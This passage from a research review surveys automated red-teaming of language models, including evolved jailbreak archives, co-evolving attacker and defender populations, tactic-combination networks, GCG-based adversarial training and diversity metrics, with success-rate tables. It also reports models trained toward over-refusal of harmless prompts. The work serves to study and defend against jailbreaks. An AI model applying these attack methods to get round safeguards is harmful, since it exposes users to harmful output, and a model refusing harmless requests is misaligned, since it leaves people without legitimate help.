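Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. The population might approximate an equilibrium mixture, or it might just raise the chance that one adversary is strong. They also ask whether a single adversary with its own source of randomness would do as well. This question is especially relevant to language models because they already sample their output, so one attacker can in principle produce a wide mixture of attacks. In practice, rewarding the attacker for success tends to narrow that mixture, as it did for the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained.

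### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

In 1990, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put lists of numbers in order, alongside lists that were hard for them to sort. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that evolving the lists too significantly improved the networks. Researchers hoped for an arms race in which each side would keep forcing the other to improve, but later experiments often disappointed them. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) notes that previous competitive experiments had not shown long-term global progress.

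Co-evolving populations can cycle instead of improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, describe a population that "chases its own tail", repeating earlier strategies although each step looks like an improvement. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes a similar problem, the "mediocre stable state", in which both populations keep returning to a few strategies and neither gets better.

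Forgetting means losing the ability to beat an old opponent. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) distinguishes it from overspecialisation, in which a player learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest. Results against current opponents may not reveal either failure. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon look for forgetting by sampling champions from across a whole run and having them all play each other. If a later champion loses to an opponent that its ancestor could beat, the population has forgotten how to beat that opponent.

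One remedy for forgetting is to train against past opponents, which co-evolution researchers keep in a *hall of fame*. As the hall grows, old opponents take up more and more of the training. *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* (Miconi and Channon) reports an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with simulated predators and prey. Players evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, though in some of the more complex settings they lost to players evolved without one. Experiments with language models have measured gains from training against past opponents, but a defender that beats every attacker from its own run may still be weak against attackers from another run.

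*Disengagement* occurs when one side gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. Scores are then identical within each side, so selection can't favor better individuals and both sides stop improving.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate this with a simple game. Each player is a string of 100 bits, and the player with more ones wins. When mutation works the same way in both populations, both reach 100 ones. When mutation favours ones in one population and zeros in the other, the populations can separate. Selection then has no effect, and they drift towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the favoured side and 25 for the other.

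MART ran short of working attacks after four rounds, so it seems to have come close to disengagement. A judge that reports only success or failure makes disengagement worse. Miconi and Channon avoid this problem by comparing two members of the same population against the same opponent on a continuous scale, so a narrow defeat scores higher than a heavy one.

Another remedy, reduced virulence, stops rewarding the stronger side for winning too often. If x is a player's share of wins relative to the best in its population, its fitness is 2x/v − x²/v², where v lies between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At v = 0.5, fitness peaks at x = 0.5 and falls to zero at x = 1. This may keep a weak defender learning, but it would be an odd way to select attacks, since developers most need to know about the ones that always work. They could store those attacks separately and bring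 them back once the defender has improved.

### Evolving populations of red-team language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to jailbreaks. The game is a conversation with three attacks and three replies. The first attack comes from an existing dataset, and an attacker model writes the other two. The attackers, defenders and judge are based on the same 3-billion-parameter chat model. The judge gives each exchange a toxicity score, and any score above zero counts as a successful attack. The attacker earns that score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender earns the negative of the attacker's reward.

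In each iteration, a new attacker trains against a mixture of the existing defenders and joins the attacker population. The researchers then train a new defender in the same way. They prove that the process converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if, among other conditions, the diversity measure is concave and the weight on the diversity bonus shrinks to zero. The proof applies to the limit of infinitely many iterations with nearly optimal responses, but the experiment ran for 15 iterations, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee nearly optimal responses.

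Ma and colleagues tracked *exploitability*, the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed the same. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, and would be zero at an exact equilibrium. The success rate of the opening attacks dropped from 52% to 1%, and that of the later attacks settled at about 10%. The attackers also became stronger, with their success rate against the original defender rising from 40% at the start to about 70% at the end.

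For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender separately, each against a fixed opponent. Both beat the opponent they had trained against and lost to models from the population:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Original | +10.02 |
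| Trained against a fixed defender | From the population | −6.90 |

These results are good evidence against training with a frozen opponent. They don't show that a population is better than one attacker and one defender that keep adapting to each other, because Ma and colleagues didn't test that. The population also used far more training in total, because every iteration trained a new attacker and a new defender on about 20,000 conversations each, roughly as many as a baseline model trained on.

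The attackers had uneven success against other companies' models. On the third attack of the conversation, the attacker from iteration 12 succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat 3.5, compared with 19% for the fixed-opponent attacker. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 13% and 3%. But the attacker from iteration 5 was only about as good as the fixed-opponent one against most of the eight models, so belonging to the population was evidently not enough to make an attacker strong.

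The judge is another weak point. It rated some ordinary political headlines as highly harmful, though another widely used toxicity detector did not flag them. Stock refusals earned the defenders high rewards, so part of the fall in attack success may reflect over-refusal, even though the training included a term meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

Ma and colleagues also claim to confirm that red-teaming has the shape of a "spinning top". Under this hypothesis, a game has many cycles at middling levels of skill and few at the top, so players need varied opponents to get through the middle. Their evidence is that the spread of payoffs grew and then shrank during training. But payoffs can also spread out because some models are stronger than others. In their cross-tests, later attackers generally did better and later defenders resisted more, much as one would expect in a hierarchy.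 To establish cycles, they would have to show attacks and defences beating one another in a circle, as in the invented table.

### Scoring each side against every opponent

Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose a different design, borrowed from simulated wargames. It would keep a population of jailbreak strategies and a population of guardrails, such as system prompts, classifiers and refusal policies. Every strategy would face every guardrail, and each would receive a score aggregated over all its opponents. The two populations would take turns evolving, with one held fixed while the other changed. This is a position paper with no language-model experiment, so the evidence for the method comes from wargames.

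Attackers would be scored on success and on avoiding detection, and guardrails on blocking harmful answers and on not refusing harmless requests. The method keeps these scores separate and drops a candidate only if another candidate on the same side is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The developer can then choose between, say, a strict guardrail and a more permissive one.

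Raj and Deb also suggest measuring the pressure on each side with a quantity they call movement. It compares what a side can achieve against an opponent that doesn't resist with what it achieves after co-evolution. For an attacker, the starting point would be its success rate against an undefended model, and the drop from that rate after co-evolution would measure the pressure from the guardrails.

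Testing every attacker against every guardrail takes a lot of compute. With 50 of each, every generation needs 2,500 evaluations, and each evaluation takes at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb expect that developers will have to test only a sample of opponents or predict the results with a model that needs less compute. They also leave open whether the process would remain stable with many populations that update at different times.

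An average score can also hide a serious weakness. In the invented example, each specialised defender has the same average attack success rate as the mixture, 40%, but a worst case of 70%. A guardrail that blocks 99 attacks but always fails against one other has an average of only 1%. Adding the worst result as a separate criterion would expose both problems.

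## Search experiments on the number and variety of attacks found

Much of the experimental work on evolved attacks is simpler than the contests that game theory describes. Researchers keep the target frozen and compare how many attacks different searches find and how varied those attacks are. These experiments can show that one search finds attacks better than another, but because the target never changes, they can't show that training on those attacks would produce a better defender.

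Some of these studies gave some searches more queries to the target than others, and claims about variety depend heavily on how the researchers measure it.

### Measuring variety

An attacker's success rate can rise while it narrows to a single trick, as happened with the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites this kind of narrowing as a reason to track the variety of attacks alongside their success rate. Researchers mostly track variety in three ways.

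*Self-BLEU* measures how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the rest of the collection. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more variety. It compares only wording, so the same trick in different words counts as new.

*Embedding distance* compares meanings instead. The usual score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings, over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The average can be misleading. For example, a collection with 50 rewordings of each of two unrelated prompts contains only two attacks, but it scores about 0.51 because 2,450 of its 4,950 pairs have a similarity near 1 and the other 2,500 have one near 0.

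*Coverage* is the share of cells in a grid that hold a prompt. The *QD-score* (for quality and diversity) adds up the harm score of each cell's best prompt. Both depend on the categories that the researchers chose. Attacks that fit no category aren't counted, fifty different attacks in the same cell count as one, and coverage counts a cell even if its best prompt fails.

### Rainbow Teaming

The Rainbow Teaming experiments from 2024 targeted models that are now old, but later studies still use the method as a baseline. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 prompts in an archive successful against Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B. These rates depend on the target's system prompt. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2 an older system prompt that stressed safety, the rate fell to 51%, but the model also refused some harmless questions.

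Two ablations, versions of the method with one part removed, tested whether evolution contributes anything. One wrote every prompt from scratch instead of altering an archived one. The other mutated prompts only within their own cells, so a prompt about fraud could never become the parent of one about hacking. Both found fewer working attacks than the full method over the same number of iterations.

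Samvelyan and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they give figures for the first ablation on a different task, which was to find trivia questions that the target gets wrong. The full method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when prompts were written from scratch. It had an average quality score of 0.91 instead of 0.79 and a self-BLEU of 0.50 instead of 0.60. Reusing old prompts clearly helped, but the search still filled most of the cells without it.

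The comparison with PAIR is less controlled. PAIR uses an attacker model to repeatedly rewrite prompts for one harmful goal at a time. The researchers ran both methods on 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, using the same model to write the prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any of four responses was harmful.

| | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the final collection | 2,000 | 1,000 |
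| Successful prompts, JailbreakBench judge | 1 | 8 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Goals reached, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The query budgets probably differed greatly. Rainbow Teaming processed 64 prompts per iteration in this experiment. If it ran for the usual 2,000 iterations, it generated 128,000 candidates to fill its 1,000 places. The attacker model also matters. According to the JailbreakBench judge, PAIR reached one goal in this experiment and Rainbow Teaming reached seven, but an earlier PAIR run with a different attacker reached four.

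Even by the more lenient judge, only 6.6% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts worked here, compared with 92% in the main experiments. In those experiments the search could use any request within a risk category, and it presumably found requests that the target would answer. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour.

A higher success rate can also come with a less varied collection of attacks, which is less useful to a defender. Without the filter that discards near-copies of the parent prompt, 99% of the attacks in the archive succeeded instead of 92%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A standard compression program, which exploits repetition, shrank the unfiltered archive about sixfold and the filtered one about threefold.

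The researchers also tested each archive on models it had not evolved against. The table gives success rates according to Llama Guard, again with four responses per prompt.

| Archive evolved against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
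| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, attacks succeeded about half as often on a new model as on the model they were evolved against. Attacks evolved against the Llama models usually worked on the two weaker models, but attacks evolved against the weaker models rarely worked on the Llama models. An archive evolved against an easy target therefore does little to predict which attacks will work on a hard one.

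### Several trained attackers

Wang and colleagues measured their four trained attackers on their grid of 154 cells, so the highest possible QD-score is also 154. The two main methods they compared against each train a single attacker. REINFORCE rewards it only for eliciting harmful responses, and GFlowNets trains it to produce prompts with probability proportional to their reward instead of concentrating on the best one. The table gives QD-scores, with coverage in brackets.

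| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning on labelled examples only | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Four attackers, full method | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The reinforcement learning methods had equal numbers of evaluations and training steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is weak evidence about which approach is better. Rainbow Teaming started with raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers learned from a set that PAIR had already improved, and Wang and colleagues do not state that Rainbow Teaming had the same query budget.

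Most of the full method's advantage over GFlowNets comes from filling more cells. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score of about 0.7 for both methods on Llama 3.1. The attacker in the fourth row learned from examples labelled with their risk category and style, without reinforcement learning, and covered at least as much of the grid as GFlowNets. Telling an attacker which cell to aim for may help explain why the full method fills so many cells, and it may matter more than having several attackers.

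The grid also favours the full method, because that method is rewarded for matching the assigned cell and its rivals are not. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles to check that the method wasn't just exploiting the original labelling model. The full method still led GFlowNets, by 96.2 to 71.7 on Llama 3.1. However, the harm scores came from the same classifier that had supplied the training reward.

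Some direct evidence suggests that the number of attackers matters. In a first experiment on smaller targets, several attackers trained with the GFlowNets objective did better than one. But on Gemma 2 9B, the QD-score rose only from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. With four attackers, the score ranged from 87.3 to 93.9 depending on how often the researchers reassigned the styles, so part of the apparent benefit of a larger population could be noise.

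Wang and colleagues also took the prompts found against Gemma 2 9B and tested them on five larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. The full method's prompts transferred best.

### How much evolution adds to a search

In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with a pool of only 12 attack prompts. Their method, RTPE, shows a language model one strong and one weak example from the pool, along with a literary text to vary the style, and prompts it to write a new attack. Every new prompt joins the pool with its score. A second stage rewrites the resulting prompts by narrowing their topics, reordering or shortening them, or turning them into dialogues.

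The first stage had an average success rate of 67% across seven models, compared with 47% for the best of five baselines that also write new prompts from examples. Its self-BLEU was 0.39, compared with 0.55 for the most varied baseline. Its embedding score was 0.49, only slightly above the best baseline's 0.46 and just below the score of the imaginary collection with two attacks. Li and colleagues report no common query budget for the comparison. GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks, judged the responses and was one of the targets, although people reviewed the responses with middling scores.

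Keeping weak examples was useful. When a second strong example replaced the weak one, the success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 80% to 68% and the prompts became slightly less varied. This is consistent with the argument for keeping mediocre candidates in an archive, but the contrast between strong and weak examples may simply have helped the model identify what made an attack work.

The second stage shows a weakness in the variety measures. The shortened prompts had the best scores of all the versions tested, with a self-BLEU of 0.30 and an embedding score of 0.55, but cutting words from an existing prompt doesn't create a new kind of attack. These prompts also succeeded less often, 56% of the time.

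*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a full system with the same system without mutation, which isolates what evolution contributes. The full system starts from selected examples, has a language model write new prompts for six categories of failure, and then mutates those prompts. The categories include leaking private data, misusing tools and gaming a test's scoring. The target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

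With equal query budgets, the full system found 47 validated failures, while AdvPrompter, an automated attacker, found 23. Standard attack templates found 18, three human experts 12, and random prompts 5. Some of the system's lead probably comes from its instructions, which were written specifically for the six categories used to score every method. AdvPrompter, by contrast, is designed to produce jailbreaks.

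Removing mutation reduced the number of failures the system found from 47 to 35, a drop of about a quarter, and the number of novel attack patterns from 12 to 7. In a second analysis, which adds the components one at a time, the system had already found 42 failures before mutation was added. Both figures appear to describe the same configuration, so evolution's contribution could be 12 failures or only 5. Either way, the choice of starting examples mattered more, since removing that step left 28 failures.

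On the same system, doubling the maximum number of prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the number of failures found only from 47 to 49, so the search had nearly run out of failures it could find. Without the requirement to cover all six categories, the search still found 44 failures, but they all fell into two categories.

Shelar and Desell tested the effect of population structure more directly in their follow-up study. They compared an evolutionary search without species to four versions that divided prompts into species in different ways. They ran each of the five searches ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, always starting from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the attacks and served as the target, and a moderation tool scored its responses from 0 to 1.

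| Version | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|
| Density method, either measure of similarity | 0.80 |
| Leader method, embeddings | 0.69 |
| Leader method, logical implication | 0.63 |
| No species | 0.60 |

The runs varied widely, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. With embeddings, the density method's estimated advantage over the leader method was 0.05 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22). With logical implication it was 0.16, and the interval barely included zero. In every version, including those with species, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

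Two versions with the same score could produce very different collections. When the density method used logical implication, which lumped nearly all the grouped prompts together, 70 of the prompts scoring above 0.9 belonged to no species. They covered only seven topics, and 34 shared the topic of a single starting prompt. With embeddings, it produced 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9, and these covered 20 topics. The collection made with embeddings would be much more useful for finding gaps in a model's training, but neither the median score nor the number of species is a reliable measure of this.

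### Learning without evolution

A search can learn from its successes without keeping an evolving population. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers had collected from the internet. The earlier system, WildTeaming, combined them at random, but Zymet and colleagues trained a neural network with only about 2,200 weights to choose the combinations.

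In each trial, the network evaluates 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. For each pair, it estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random score from the resulting distribution. It picks the pair with the highest score, which is sometimes one with a very uncertain estimate. An attacker model turns this pair into a prompt, the target responds, and the network learns from the judge's verdict. A successful pair can't be used again. One setting controls how strongly the network favours what has already worked.

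Random combination and both versions of the network had 10,000 trials each. These are the results against Llama 3 70B:

| | Random | Network, more exploration | Network, more exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of the attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

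The exploiting network found five times as many successful attacks as random combination, but these covered only 1.2 times as many requests because the network kept trying new tactics on requests that the target had handled badly. The exploring network found fewer attacks but covered more requests, and its attacks were about as varied as the random ones. The better choice depends on whether a developer needs many examples of known weak points or a wider survey. Both networks are limited to what the collection contains, and Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out that the successful attacks fell into categories already documented in the original collection.

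The network's learning also transferred to other targets. After training on the weaker Mistral 7B, the exploiting network succeeded in 25% of trials against Llama 3 70B without further learning, compared with 9% for random combination and 45% for a network trained on Llama 3 70B. Rainbow Teaming's archives transferred badly from weaker to stronger targets, but they contain fixed prompts, whereas the network learned a rule for choosing ingredients, which still lets the attacker write new prompts for the new target.

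Zymet and colleagues also compared their method with others on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. It succeeded on 93% of the behaviours against Llama 3 70B, compared with the 24% they list for Rainbow Teaming. The comparison is uneven because their network had already trained for 10,000 trials and then had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour, while the other methods' figures came from an earlier publication. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a 1.8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 93%. They did not give random combination the same 150 attempts, which would have shown how much of the result came from learning. They also did not run an evolutionary search for the same number of trials, so it is unclear whether evolving prompts finds more than learning to combine ingredients that people had already collected.

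## Fine-tuning a model on a generated collection of attacks

Developers can use attacks found by any search method for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers have tried this with attacks from very different sources, from evolved archives to the tricks of ordinary chatbot users. Most report that the attacks almost stop working after training. That result is fairly easy to get when the test and training attacks come from the same source, so results on attacks from other sources are more informative.

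### Training on Rainbow Teaming's archives

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of 100 prompts each against Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. They used the larger Llama 2 70B, with a system prompt written for the purpose, to generate safe refusals to the 1,200 training prompts, then fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals.

| | Before | After |
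|---|---|---|
| Success of the held-out archives, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the held-out archives, Llama Guard as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a search run against the model itself | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
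| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The 0.3% is one prompt out of 300. The 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, with the same mutator, judge and 100 combinations of risk and style as the training prompts. For every held-out prompt, the training set contained twelve written for the same combination. The 0.3% therefore measures how well the model learned to refuse the kind of prompt this search had already produced.

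The researchers got the 39% figure by running the search again with the trained model as its target, so the search could drop attacks that no longer worked and build on those that still did. This adaptive evaluation comes closer to what a determined attacker would do, although an attacker with a different method might do better.

The number of tries also differs, since each held-out prompt was a single finished attack, while the new search may have had about 240 tries at each cell. If every try were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of only 0.2% per try would be enough to fill 39% of the cells with working attacks, so the two figures are compatible. The same arithmetic gives about 1% per try for the original search, so training would have made the model about five times harder to attack, rather than three hundred. This is only a rough guide, because real searches build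 on earlier tries and some cells are easier than others.

PAIR's fall to zero is more encouraging, because PAIR contributed nothing to the training data. But PAIR had barely worked even before the model was fine-tuned. Only 14 of its 2,000 prompts succeeded in the earlier comparison, and the 14% is probably those 14 successes divided by the 100 goals.

Samvelyan and colleagues didn't fine-tune a second copy of the model for comparison, either on 1,200 attacks written by people or on 1,200 prompts that a language model had written from scratch. Their result is good evidence that an evolved archive makes useful training data, but it isn't evidence that evolution made the data useful, since training on 1,200 refusals to any reasonably varied set of attacks might have produced much of the same improvement.

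The side effects of this fine-tuning look small. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the slight drop in helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts, and expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would cancel it. However, none of these tests used harmless prompts that look like attacks, the prompts a model is most likely to refuse by mistake after this kind of training.

### Tactics gathered from real users

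*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows how much hidden work a collection of attacks can require. It introduced WildTeaming, the system whose requests and tactics Zymet and colleagues later reused. The researchers began with about 16,850 prompts from public logs of real chatbot conversations, all of which had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then found 105,000 uses of tactics across the whole collection, and the researchers merged similar ones to get about 5,700 distinct tactics.

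A language model makes each attack by rewriting a plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or have lost their harmful intent. The attacks in the training set are not selected for success against a target or used to produce a second generation, so their variety comes from the users' inventiveness and the random combinations of tactics.

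The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. It contains direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and harmless requests that use jailbreak tactics. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each kind, and then repeated the training, leaving out some of the kinds.

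| Safety data added | Success of direct harmful requests | Success of jailbreak templates written by people | Success of held-out WildJailbreak attacks | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
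| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts had the best score against held-out attacks, 0.2%, but it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. This barely showed on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test that uses plain questions, where refusals of harmless questions rose from 8.8% with the full training set to 10.0%. Samvelyan and colleagues' model was also trained only on attacks and refusals, so part of its 0.3% could come from the same over-refusal, and their benchmarks would probably have missed it.

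The model fine-tuned on the full set also resisted attacks like those in its training data better than it resisted other kinds. Held-out WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, while the jailbreak templates, which came from a different source, succeeded 14% of the time.

The row for existing public safety data is the closest thing here to a comparison with older human-written attacks, but it supports only limited conclusions. *WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't present the two datasets as equal in size, and their answers also differ. Much of the public data consists of pairs of responses in which one is merely better than the other, and the researchers suspect that the better response was often not good enough to imitate. That would explain why direct harmful requests succeeded more often after training on this data than after training with no safety data. The public data also contained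 simpler attacks. The samples the researchers analysed averaged fewer than about two tactics per prompt, compared with about six in the prompts from real users.

A comparison between a small evolved archive and a large human collection would partly measure the difference in size. Adding just 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model clearly safer, but raising a combined measure of safe refusals and helpful answers above 95% required mixing up to 60,000 of them with 150,000 general examples.

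Later work still uses WildJailbreak as a source of prompts. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, takes 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless direct requests from it, and the attacker rewrites them during training.

### A pool refreshed by one algorithm

A collection fixed before training can't adapt as the defender learns. *HarmBench* (2024), best known as a benchmark, also introduced R2D2, a training method that keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continues improving them while the defender trains. R2D2 improves them with a single algorithm, GCG, which uses the model's gradients to adjust a string of characters until the model is likely to begin a compliant answer.

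GCG takes about 20 minutes per attack on a model of this size, so building eight new attacks for each of R2D2's 500 training steps would take over 1,300 hours on one processor. R2D2 instead draws eight attacks from the pool at each step, improves each a little against the current model, trains on the results and puts them back. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep some variety. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

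The training penalises two things at once. If f(t | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with the compliant text t, and r is a fixed refusal, the two penalties are

−log(1 − f(t | x)) and −log f(r | x)

The first term pushes the model away from complying, and the second pulls it towards refusing. A third term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. The pool of attacks needs refreshing because the first term shrinks as the model learns to resist them. The penalty is 2.3 when the model would comply with probability 0.9, but only 0.01 once training has brought that probability down to 0.01. At that point, the model learns almost nothing more from the attack.

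The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared it with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no safety training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Few-shot sampling | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP (tree search) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

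Although R2D2 trains the model against strings of odd characters, it also blocked most human jailbreaks and most of the readable prompts that AutoDAN evolves. It may have worked against AutoDAN because AutoDAN's fitness score is the likelihood of a compliant response, which R2D2 trains the model to lower. R2D2 did little against PAIR and TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in fluent language.

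The contrast is even greater on the benchmark's plain, self-contained requests. When asked directly, the trained model complied with only 1% of them, compared with 83% for Zephyr. After a tree search reworked the requests, it complied with 76.5%, compared with 83% for Zephyr. Testing with only direct requests or GCG would have made the trained model look very safe.

*HarmBench* concludes that defenders may need to train against several different kinds of attack. Its result supports that idea but doesn't test it, since the study trained no model on a mixture. A population might provide variety as well as a large, fresh supply of attacks. R2D2 kept many attacks and updated them throughout training, but one algorithm produced them all, and neither the size of the pool nor its freshness made up for the lack of variety. The model trained with R2D2 also had somewhat lower general ability, scoring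 6.0 on a test of conversation, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

### Sampling varied attacks

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a single attacker to produce a wide range of attacks instead of storing attacks in cells. They use a GFlowNet, one of the single-attacker methods that Wang and colleagues compared with their own. The reward multiplies a measure of how harmful the target's responses are by a measure of how natural the prompt sounds.

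The two measures are hard to balance, and against well-defended targets the attacker often wrote natural but harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that passed a threshold on both measures, returned the attacker to its starting weights, and fine-tuned it on the collection, weighting each prompt equally. This raised the attacker's success rate against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 12% to 85%.

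An attacker trained with REINFORCE, which rewards only success, had a higher success rate on the same target (98%), but its prompts were almost identical to one another. They failed completely on nine of ten other models, while the varied prompts had success rates between 23% and 77% across all ten.

Lee and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers and had Gemma 2B write refusals to them. They then fine-tuned six copies of the model, one on each set, and tested every copy against every attacker. The copy trained on the varied prompts was the most robust to the other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. None of the other copies could withstand the varied prompts.

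All six sets were the same size, so size doesn't confound the comparison, but they held very different numbers of working attacks. At the success rates measured on Gemma 2B, a set of 1,024 prompts would include about 870 working attacks from the two-stage attacker, about 1,000 from REINFORCE, and none from an attacker with a novelty bonus. The REINFORCE attacks, however, would amount to one attack repeated. The result shows that training data should be both effective and varied, but it can't separate the effects of the two properties.

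### Retraining the target and restarting the attacker

Even an attacker that aims for variety tends to settle on whatever is easiest to find. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the example of a GFlowNet attacker whose prompts were nearly all about finding out where somebody lives. Their remedy is to change the target during the search:

1. An attacker trains against the target, and every prompt that works goes into a store.
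2. The researchers fine-tune the target to refuse everything in the store, so those prompts stop earning a reward.
3. They return the attacker to its starting weights, clear its practice memory and begin again.

After five rounds, a final attacker learns from the prompts of all the rounds, and 1,024 of its prompts become the defender's training set. Pooling the rounds helps keep the defender from resisting only the latest attacks. The procedure resembles game-theoretic methods that add a new best response to a pool, though it runs only one attacker at a time and uses no mutation or crossover. The procedure added only 6% to the training time.

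Yun and colleagues compared the method with five others, including two that imitate prompts from public datasets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each row is a source of 1,024 training prompts, and each column is a source of test attacks.

| Defender trained on prompts from | REINFORCE | Novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
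|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| A model shown public examples | 72% | 49% | 81% | 83% |
| A model fine-tuned on public examples | 65% | 48% | 74% | 77% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty bonus | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

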